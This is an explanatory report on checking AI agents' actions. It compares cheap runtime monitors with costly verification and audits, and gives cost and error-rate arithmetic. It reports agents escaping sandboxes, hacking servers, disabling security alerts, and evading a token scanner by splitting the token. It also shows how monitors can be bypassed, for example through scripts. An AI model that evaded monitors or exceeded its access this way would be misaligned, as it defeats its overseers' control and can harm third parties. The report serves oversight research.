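# Cheap continuous monitoring versus costly verification of AI agent actions

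## The two kinds of check and what the overseer pays for each

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to finish a task a person has given it, for example by running code, editing files, browsing websites or sending messages. An overseer has to find out whether these actions are acceptable. The overseer may be the system's developer, the company that operates it or the user who set the task, and decides how to check the agent and what happens when a check fails.

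Overseers can check an agent's actions with runtime monitors or with verification. A runtime monitor is a program or model that evaluates all or nearly all of the agent's behaviour while it runs or shortly after. It uses few resources per action, but it makes mistakes. "Verification" is a looser term for several far more reliable methods, most of which take too many resources to apply to everything an agent does.

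### What there is to check

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law-review article, compares language models that produce content on request to copilots, and agents to autopilots. A user gives an agent an open-ended goal, and the agent plans and carries out the task using search engines, spreadsheets and other software, with little human involvement. In one of the article's examples, the user tells the agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, whether it may delegate work to other agents, or when it should ask the user for consent.

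An action is a single use of a tool, such as one command, edit or message. The agent reads the tool's output, then acts again. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring such agents, records a task as an ordered list of pairs, each containing an action and the tool's output. This list, together with any reasoning the agent writes down, is the agent's trajectory. Overseers need the trajectory because single actions are often ambiguous. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it a minute earlier, but very harmful if it holds the only copy of a customer's records.

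Reading every trajectory closely would take more people than any overseer has. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that, by the company's own count, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human researcher's workday by mid-August 2026. A researcher who did nothing but watch would have about three agents to follow at once throughout the day.

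More staff would not fully solve the problem either. Kolt points out that complete monitoring is rarely possible even with human agents, because people often hire an agent for skills they lack and so cannot judge the work. Some decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard for anyone to evaluate when the agent makes them. The overseer also cannot settle the matter by testing the agent thoroughly beforehand. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every environment it might meet, so the company relies on proxies.

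### Runtime monitors and three things called verification

Monitors range from fixed rules to language models that read the whole trajectory, but most give the trajectory a suspicion score and raise a flag if the score passes a threshold. In *Back to Basics*, flagged trajectories go to a human supervisor. Human time is scarce, so the overseer first runs the monitor on harmless trajectories and sets the threshold so that it flags only a small, chosen share of them. A flag is therefore a reason to review the trajectory, not proof that the agent did anything wrong.

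Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property in every possible run. For example, if an agent can write files only through one small program, an engineer could prove that this program never writes outside a named folder. The proof would be complete before the agent acts, and it would cover every request, including those nobody had thought of. Engineers have produced proofs of this type for the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating system kernel.

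A full check is a resource-intensive examination of one action or output through exhaustive testing, investigation or expert review. For example, an engineer might read the agent's code change line by line, run it in an isolated copy of the system and compare the logs with the agent's account. The result applies only to that code change.

A random audit applies the same examination to actions the overseer picks at random, whether or not a monitor has flagged them. Because any action can be picked, the overseer can also use the results to estimate how often harm occurs among the actions nobody examined. A randomly selected action has been audited only if it gets that full examination. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity that its first monitors pass and sends it on for further review. The next reviewer is an AI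 model, so at that stage the sample has been monitored a second time but not fully checked.

Computer scientists use "runtime verification" for software that checks a running program against a formal rule. Despite the name, this report counts such software as a runtime monitor, because it checks only the current run and proves nothing about other runs.

### What each check covers, costs and requires

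| | Runtime monitor | Formal verification | Full check | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All or nearly all actions, wherever the overseer runs it | Every possible run, for the stated property | One action or output | The actions drawn, plus an estimate for the rest |
| Cost per action | From almost nothing to many times the agent's own computing | A large sum once, and again when the system changes | High every time | High for each action drawn |
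| Timing | Before the action, during the run or afterwards | Before the agent runs | Usually afterwards; before, if the action can wait | Usually afterwards |
| Needed in advance | Rules, instructions or examples, and a threshold | An exact property and a model of the system | A standard that an examiner can apply | The same standard, and a sampling rate |
| Errors | Misses and false alarms | None on the property, if the model matches the real system | Few | Few on the actions drawn; no detection elsewhere |

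A monitor can cover a wide range of actions, but only if someone has switched it on. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says that the company had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on those evaluations. OpenAI has since extended them to every evaluation, every reinforcement-learning run and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. A proof, by contrast, covers every run but only one property, so the file-writing program in the example above could still write nonsense inside the permitted folder.

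Monitoring methods can differ greatly in how much computing they use. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compared two ways of monitoring the same agents. A readout of the agent's internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it works, added about one part in 100 million to the agent's computing. A language model that reasoned about each decision used 4 to 8 times as much computing as the agent's own turn, even under the most favourable conditions. For agents with a mixture-of-experts design, which activate only a fraction of their parameters at each step, the multiple was 41 to 64.

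A monitor can cost more than the agent it watches and still be cheap compared with a person. When the researchers ran 24 monitor calls together, each call used 3.2 seconds of one graphics processor's time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, each call cost just under a fifth of a cent.

A full check takes more resources because the examiner has to gather evidence that the trajectory does not contain. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's closer investigations use an AI investigator that reconstructs the sequence of events, runs code in isolation and, for sensitive work, compares the agent's records with network logs and other system data. OpenAI reserves these steps for cases that an earlier check has flagged.

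A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect can prevent harm rather than only reveal it, but the agent has to wait for the result. The reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew* took 33 seconds for a single call, while the agents' own turns took 6 to 30 seconds. Running it before every action would have made each turn two to seven times as long. The internal readout took millionths of a second, after an extra pass through the model that took less than a tenth of a second.

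Many overseers accept some delay in detection instead. In March 2026, OpenAI was reviewing its internal coding agents' sessions after they had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). By October, it was checking its internal coding traffic at the end of each turn, according to NDTV Profit. In September, a model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face episode with its newer monitors running, the alert came about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI ran this test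 itself, on an incident it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about the next one. It does show that a delayed check can be early enough when the harm takes many steps. The same check would come too late to stop a single irreversible action, such as leaking a password.

The last thing an overseer has to provide is a specification, the exact statement of what counts as correct or permitted behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages (Slack is a workplace chat service). The agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A human examiner can see that the user didn't mean this, even without a written rule for the case. A proof can only show that the agent's conduct meets the specification as written. If an engineer had specified "the agent sends no Slack messages", the agent's conduct would have met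 it. Monitors fall in between, since a language model can apply a loosely worded policy but sometimes applies it wrongly.

### Counting the errors

A check's performance on a given stream of actions depends on three numbers. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, which depends on the agent and its work and does not change with a better monitor.

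A lower alarm threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent work, which is why *Back to Basics* defines a good monitor as one with the highest recall at a fixed ceiling on false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a simple monitor that tracks whether a coding agent is stuck in a loop. With the threshold high enough to produce no false alarms, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures. These were failed tasks, not harmful acts, but the same trade-off applies. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which monitors built on formal rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

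That last figure is less bad than it looks, because a run contains many actions. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, and the alarms are independent, about 30% of harmless 35-action runs will contain at least one. Anyone comparing two monitors therefore has to check whether each paper reports error rates per action or per run.

With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the share of flags that are right is

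$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

When harm is rare, $b$ is tiny and the second term in the denominator dominates, so most flags are on harmless actions even if the monitor is good. Overseers seldom know $b$ with confidence. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that monitors may miss misbehaviour, so a count of confirmed cases tends to be lower than the true number.

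### An invented example

This example uses an invented agent service and invented figures. The service takes 1,000,000 actions a week, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A monitor costs $0.001 per action, has a recall of 80% and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. A full check costs $10, finds 99% of the harmful actions it examines and never labels a harmless one harmful.

Suppose first that the overseer uses only the monitor. Checking the week's 1,000,000 actions at $0.001 each costs $1,000. The monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful actions and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. About one in 126 of the 10,079 flags is therefore correct, and the overseer doesn't know which ones. Harmful actions would have to be over 120 times as common for more than half the flags to be correct. Blocking every flagged action would stop 80 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, and the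 other 20 harmful actions would still go through.

Now suppose the overseer gives every action a full check. This costs 1,000,000 × $10 = $10 million a week. The checks find 99 of the 100 harmful actions, with no false alarms, at roughly $101,000 for each one found. Compared with no checking, this is worth the money only if the average harmful action would do at least that much damage and the check comes early enough to prevent it. The price is far too high for an agent that answers customer emails, but it might be reasonable for one that controls a power station.

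Both calculations assume that the agent's behaviour stays fixed. An agent that responds to being caught, or that training has shaped to satisfy the monitor, could change both the 100 and the 80%. Even if its behaviour does stay fixed, an overseer who can use only one check must choose between paying $1,000 for a list in which more than 99% of the entries are wrong and paying $10 million for an answer that is almost always right.

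## How runtime monitors judge an agent's actions

Runtime monitors differ widely in cost to run, recall and false-alarm rate, largely because they use different information. The simplest apply fixed rules to each tool call. Activation probes measure the internal activations of the agent's model as it works. The most flexible monitors are language models that read the transcript and give a verdict.

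### Fixed rules over tool calls

A rule monitor sits between the agent and its tools. It receives each proposed tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the details the agent has filled in, such as a command or a file path. It compares the call with a list of patterns and then allows it, blocks it or prompts the user to decide, always giving the same result for the same call.

*AgentWall* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind for agents that run on a user's own computer. Under the default rules, an agent could read files in its project folder but not the user's private login key. The monitor blocked a command to delete a whole database table and requested the user's approval before letting the agent delete rows from one. It failed one test, blocking the deletion of a temporary folder instead of requesting approval. Decisions took 0.2 milliseconds on average. *Formal Policy Enforcement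 for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated airline and retail customer-service policies into logical rules and measured a median decision time of 0.19 milliseconds on the server with 32 agents running at once.

Running the rules therefore takes almost no computation, and most of the effort goes into writing them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can be consistent and still be wrong. If the rule's author forgot an exception, the monitor will make the same mistake every time that exception comes up.

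Many policies are also hard to write as fixed rules. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. A language model sorted the files' statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the 2,116 statements, 1,361 were policies, meaning instructions about what an agent should do or avoid. About 83% of the policies concerned something software can observe, such as a command or a file's contents. Only 26.4% of these observable policies included every command and path a rule would need. Someone could therefore turn only about 22% of all the policies into rules without knowing more about the project or the task.

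"Never push to main directly" is an easy rule to monitor, since a monitor can look for that command. "Run the full test suite before committing" is harder because someone has to work out which command runs the project's tests, and the monitor has to track whether the agent has run it. Whether an agent has broken a ban on updating software packages without approval depends on what the user has said in the current session.

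Agents can also get around a rule without breaking it. If an agent writes a script containing a forbidden command and then runs it, a monitor that checks tool calls detects only a request to run a script. Zheng and colleagues' system therefore applies its rules inside the operating system, which handles every program the script starts. This made agent tasks take 1.9% longer. Even there, a rule that checks for the program "git" would miss a different program that does the same job.

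Users weaken rules too, usually to avoid being interrupted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

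### Activation probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. An activation probe takes one of these lists, $h$, and computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b.$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, then adds up the results and a constant, $b$, to get a score. Engineers record the model's activations on examples labelled harmful or harmless. They then adjust $b$ and the weights $w$, without changing the model, until the scores separate the two groups.

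When a probe scores each token separately, engineers have to decide how to combine the scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the average, the highest score, the last score and several weighted averages. They trained their probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which serious harm was possible, such as requests for medical advice. Averages that covered the whole text worked best, and the last score alone worked badly.

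Each layer of that model has 8,192 activations per token, so the probe's weighted sum takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations. Reading the same token with a separate 70-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, which is more than eight million times as many. This comparison assumes that the agent's model has already computed the activations and that the overseer can read them. Overseers usually can't read them if they rent the model through another company's interface.

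McKenzie and colleagues' best probe was slightly less accurate than the best language model they tested. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the model caught 55%. At those rates, a probe in the example service would catch 43 of the week's 100 harmful actions and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one flag in 234 would be correct.

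Some of the errors came from single words. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit until the researchers removed the word "emergency". The word "responsible" could make it miss a prompt promoting "responsible money laundering". A harmful request also scored lower when it followed a harmless one, such as planning a trip to Barcelona.

These tests used conversations, but a probe on an agent has to predict what the agent is about to do. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested such a probe on an agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agent was given tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in a tool's output. The probe read the model's activations after the agent received those instructions but before it acted. Gao ran each case ten times and recorded whether the agent obeyed the attacker.

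The probe ranked the attempts well, scoring an attempt in which the agent obeyed above one in which it didn't 92% of the time. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The 92% figure is an average over all pairs, whereas an alarm depends only on the highest scores. If even a few harmless attempts score near the top, the threshold has to be set above them, and most of the harmful attempts then fall below it.

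At a looser threshold, meant to allow 10% false alarms, a second probe that read only the last token caught 53% of the harmful cases, but its actual false-alarm rate was 18.7%. The cases Gao had used to set the threshold were evidently not representative of the test. The sample was small, with slightly fewer than the 40 harmful cases Gao had planned for, and covered one model and one type of attack. It is still enough to show that an overseer can't tell from a good ranking score how many harmful actions a probe will catch.

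Setting a threshold with a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, an overseer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that all 59 would stay below the threshold would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The same calculation gives 299 cases for the 1% rate in the example. One of Gao's tests, on an agent using business software, had only 23 such cases, too few to set a usable threshold.

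Probes can still improve a text monitor that uses little compute. On inputs from McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, Gao found that adding activations to a classifier based on words raised recall from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on a model's middle layers could detect types of tool-calling error that were absent from their training examples. But as Gao points out, a model computes its activations from the text it reads, so they contain no information about the agent's next action that isn't already in that text. A good enough monitor with access to the full text could do as well, but a probe needs less extra compute because the agent's model has already done most of the processing.

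### Language models that read the transcript

A model reviewer receives written instructions, the overseer's policy, and some or all of the agent's transcript. It can answer with a single word, such as "yes" to block, or reason about the case before giving a verdict. McKenzie and colleagues turned one-word answers into scores by giving the model two possible answers and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. The overseer can then raise or lower the threshold, as with a probe.

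The cost depends on the reviewer's size and the length of the text. McKenzie and colleagues estimate the number of operations needed to read $S$ tokens with their 70-billion-parameter model as

$$1.4 \times 10^{11} S + 1.3 \times 10^{6} S^2.$$

The first term is two operations per parameter for each token, so it doubles if either the reviewer or the transcript doubles in size. The second term comes from the model comparing each token with the others. It adds less than 4% at 4,000 tokens but equals the first term at about 107,000. Written reasoning takes extra computation because the reviewer has to produce it one token at a time.

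How often the reviewer reads the transcript can matter even more. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and each adds 500 tokens. A reviewer that reads the transcript once at the end reads 50,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole transcript after every action reads about 2.5 million, or 50 times as many. Operators can avoid much of this extra work by storing the reviewer's computations for text it has already read, or by sending it fewer actions.

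Claude Code's auto mode uses both fixed rules and a model to review actions before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the rules let through file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder. Commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same text again, this time with reasoning, and reuses nearly all the stored computations from the first pass.

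The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to approve a dangerous command, and the tools' outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions. But without this text, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, about one flag in 49 would be correct in the example service, compared with one in 126 for the invented monitor. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so the test leaves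 out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

Harder cases produce much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of authorised ones. The testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the fixed rules never passed some of the missed actions to the reviewer. The summary is second-hand and the tasks are unusual, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The result still suggests that the 17% figure would not hold where permission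 is ambiguous.

People who approve each action by hand may do even worse. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code. Clicking "approve" is also much less thorough than a full check.

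### Reviewing before or after the action

A reviewer that checks an action before it runs must judge it without knowing the result, and each false alarm interrupts the agent's work. Anthropic's system reduces this disruption by telling the agent why an action was blocked, so the agent can try a safer method. It stops the agent and consults the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

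A monitor that reviews an action after it runs can see the tool's output and the rest of the session, but it can't undo permanent damage. Auto mode's rules partly reflect this difference. Edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer because the user can inspect and undo them later, while commands that could cause permanent damage have to wait for review.

Reviewing several planned actions in one call would reduce the number of tokens needed to check each one in advance. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, estimate that each call to a reviewer uses about 655 tokens of instructions and background, plus 135 for each action. Checking eight actions per call therefore takes about 217 tokens per action, compared with about 790 when each action is checked separately. They also tested whether seeing several planned actions at once makes the reviewer more accurate.

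The researchers started with correct plans for a retail service agent and for an agent that works across several apps. In each plan, they replaced one action with an error that the software would accept, such as exchanging an item for the wrong product. A reviewer then judged the correct and altered versions in separate calls. It saw one, two, three, five or eight actions that the agent had not yet carried out, ending with the action that differed. Because the two versions were otherwise identical, the researchers could see whether showing the reviewer more actions helped it tell them apart or just made it reject both more often.

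The table shows the retail results for two of the six reviewers. The difference is the share of bad plans caught minus the share of good plans rejected, calculated before rounding, so a reviewer that rejects everything scores zero.

| Reviewer | Actions per call | Bad plans caught | Good plans rejected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 34.6 |
| | 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60.2 |
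| | 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 34.7 |
| | 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 10.8 |
| | 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.3 |
| | 2 | 100% | 19.4% | 80.6 |
| | 3 | 100% | 32.3% | 67.7 |
| | 5 | 100% | 74.2% | 25.8 |
| | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

In both settings, all six reviewers did best with one or two actions per call. Longer stretches look better when only the bad plans are counted, but this is misleading because Claude Opus 4.8 caught every bad eight-action plan by rejecting every plan. A stricter threshold for rejection didn't solve the problem. In the retail tests, longer stretches made the reviewers worse at ranking bad plans above good ones. In the multi-app tests, five of the six reviewers showed no such loss, which suggests that longer stretches mainly made those five readier to reject.

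Much of the effect occurs because the reviewer can't see the results of earlier actions. When Han and colleagues gave Llama the real results, it rejected 29.0% of good eight-action retail plans instead of 93.5%, and the difference rose from 3.5 to 49.0 points. An overseer can't supply those results before the actions have run. The position of the error also matters. A smaller reviewer, Qwen2.5-14B, caught every error in the last action of an eight-action plan but only 23.7% of errors in the fourth.

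The simple difference gives equal weight to missed errors and false rejections, but few overseers would consider them equally bad. Han and colleagues also tried other weights for false rejections, and a stretch of one or two actions remained best unless a false rejection counted for less than 0.41 of a miss. That weight has to reflect how common harmful and harmless actions are. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the example service, a longer stretch would be worth considering only if a miss were over 24,000 times as bad as a false rejection.

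The retail figures for good plans come from only 31 cases, so small differences between rows mean little. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves. The reviewers judged batches of actions that had not yet run, so the findings don't count against reading a long transcript of completed actions, which includes the results of those actions.

### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 monitor reads transcripts of that kind. When a coding session ends, a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 Thinking receives the whole conversation, including the tools' outputs and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts. Within 30 minutes the reviewer assigns a category and a severity level, and suspicious cases go to people. Auto mode's reviewer sees neither the outputs nor the reasoning. OpenAI's monitor can catch an agent that writes down a bad intention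 while its actions look normal. This works only if the agent keeps writing down its intentions, which some kinds of training may discourage.

According to Tarre, the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real session triggered the highest level. At most about one session in 10,000 therefore triggered a moderate alert, though the rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower.

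OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the monitor's recall, because employees can report only what they notice. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful actions in the example are conspicuous, such as deleting a folder someone needs, and the other 80 leave no obvious trace. If employees report 10 of the conspicuous actions, a monitor that catches all 20 of them and none of the other 80 would flag every reported case, but its recall would be 20%.

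The monitor also found incidents that employees had not reported, so the employees' list was incomplete, and nobody knows how many cases both missed. Similarly, the absence of top-level alerts doesn't rule out a well-hidden plan, because the monitor may have missed it. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real work. The monitor made no errors in a separate test where agents tried to sabotage code, but the company says that test was easier in several respects than real use.

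### Judging the whole trajectory

In one session the monitor found, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around the restriction by building a forbidden piece of code in small steps, none of which looked suspicious alone. A monitor that judged each step separately could have passed them all.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a longer-running model that later did something similar. Asked to solve a problem, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. The scanner used a fixed rule that looked for a complete token, which the text no longer contained. The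 model wrote in its reasoning that the purpose was to evade the scanner. A reviewer who saw the earlier block, the two pieces and that reasoning would easily have recognized the evasion.

Persistence makes this more likely. In another test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to make a submission on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point. An agent that works for hours can make many attempts, and it learns something from each failure about what the checks will block.

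OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the trajectory during the session. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The monitor can intervene earlier than an end-of-session review could, and it still has the results of every completed action. Han and colleagues' reviewers also received the completed history with each call, so their findings are relevant to this kind of monitor. An overseer can read the whole history while judging only one or two new actions.

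To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. OpenAI gave no recall figure, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran, so it did no damage.

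## What formal and exhaustive verification establish, and why they cost so much

OpenAI replayed old tasks and learned how its new safeguards handled them. Nobody can replay everything an agent might do, so an overseer who wants to rule out a kind of harm completely needs formal verification. It works well on small programs, but the effort required rises steeply with program size.

### A program with six states

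Suppose an agent can delete files only through a program that manages two log files, A and B. The agent selects a file, the user may approve its deletion, and the agent can then tell the program to delete it. After a deletion, the program clears the approval and starts a new log under the same name. The overseer wants to prove that the program never deletes a file unless the user has approved deleting that file.

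A state is a complete description of the program at one moment. Here it consists of the file the agent has selected (A or B) and the file the user has approved (none, A or B), which makes six states. The first version of the program has a bug that makes it delete the selected file if the user has approved either file.

A model checker is software that explores every state a system can reach. It starts from the initial state, tries each possible action, and repeats this from every new state until it finds no more. In this program, it starts with A selected and nothing approved. In one sequence it tries, the user approves A, the agent then selects B, and the program, which still holds an approval, would delete B. The model checker reports the violation and the steps that led to it, which are called a counterexample.

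An engineer fixes the bug by making the program clear the approval whenever the agent selects a different file. Now the model checker can reach only four states:

| Selected | Approved | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Select B, or the user approves A |
| B | None | Select A, or the user approves B |
| A | A | Select B, or delete A |
| B | B | Select A, or delete B |

Both deletions in the table have the right approval, so the property holds. Every run of the program, however long, is a path through these four states. Each state has two possible actions, so there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, different runs of 20 steps. The model checker covers them all by examining eight actions.

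Watching the program run gives much weaker evidence. If a tester observes a million deletions by the buggy version and all of them are correct, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below three in a million, but only if future deletions resemble the ones in the test. An agent could go years without switching files after an approval, then switch every time because of an attacker's instructions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a human taking over. That record becomes less informative if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around self-driving cars.

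### Why the number of states multiplies

Real programs have far more than six states. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number, because every earlier state can now occur with the new variable set either way. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion problem. Thirty such variables give $2^{30}$ states, about a billion. A model checker that examined a million states a second would need 18 minutes for 30 variables, 13 days for 40 and about 36,000 years for 60, even though 60 yes-or-no variables take up less than eight bytes of memory.

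Model checkers avoid some of the work by handling many states at once. Symbolic methods describe a whole set of states with one logical formula, such as "the approved file is not the selected file", and compute what each action does to the set. Bounded model checking looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps. It finds many bugs quickly, but a clean result does not rule out violations in longer runs.

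Engineers can also simplify the system before checking it, which is called abstraction. If the program managed a million files instead of two, it would have about a trillion combinations of selected and approved files. The property depends only on whether the approval is for the selected file, for some other file, or absent, so three abstract states are enough. An abstraction is sound if everything the engineer proves about it is also true of the real program. A sound abstraction can still be too crude. If it recorded only whether an approval existed, the model checker couldn't rule out that the approval was for another file, so it would reject even the corrected program.

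Theorem proving avoids listing states. The engineer looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no action can make false. For the corrected program, the invariant could be "either there is no approval, or the approval is for the selected file". It holds at the start because there is no approval. Selecting a different file clears the approval, approving sets it to the selected file, and deleting clears it, so each action leaves the invariant true. The program deletes only when there is an approval, which must therefore be for the selected file. The length of this proof does not depend on the number of files.

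However, someone has to find the invariants, and a large program may have thousands. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, so no algorithm can find the invariants for every program. Engineers therefore write these proofs with software that checks each step and fills in the easy ones.

The seL4 kernel is the best-known example of how much work formal verification takes. In 2009, its developers reported that they had proved about 8,700 lines of C code correct with about 20 person-years of work, 11 of them on the proof and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. That comes to roughly four hours of skilled work per line. Designing and writing the kernel had taken a little over two person-years. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly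 code worked correctly.

### Proving something about the neural network

An overseer could try to verify the agent's neural network, the code the agent writes, or a model of the agent in its surroundings. Verifying the network seems the most direct option, and it typically means checking whether the network gives the same answer for every input in some range. For an image classifier, the range could be every picture that differs from a photo of a dog by at most 1/255 of full brightness in each colour value of each pixel.

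Most verifiers start by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can take, but these ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only each neuron's range calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. If it splits the problem into $x$ below and above 0.5, each half gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

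Better verifiers track some relationships between neurons, which gives them narrower ranges, but they still have to split hard queries into cases. A common type of neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron that could do either may double the number of cases, so 30 of them can again produce about a billion.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 current tools, which the organisers ran on the same queries with a time limit for each. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on four types of network.

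| Task | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

When researchers first tried the aircraft queries, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per query.

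Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, the type of network language models are based on, yet the winner proved every VGG-16 query. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because VGG-16 queries had about 20 minutes each on average and transformer queries had 100 seconds. The transformer set also left out queries that a simpler method could already prove, and some VGG-16 queries allowed changes to only one pixel. Transformers are still hard to verify because they multiply values that depend on the input, which makes the ranges of possible values widen quickly. The people who built this test had to make the networks unusually shallow and narrow for verification to be feasible.

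Researchers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In another set of image classifiers trained this way, the best network for the smaller range of changes classified about 85% of pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60% as both correctly classified and safe from such changes. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds on 14% of the pictures.

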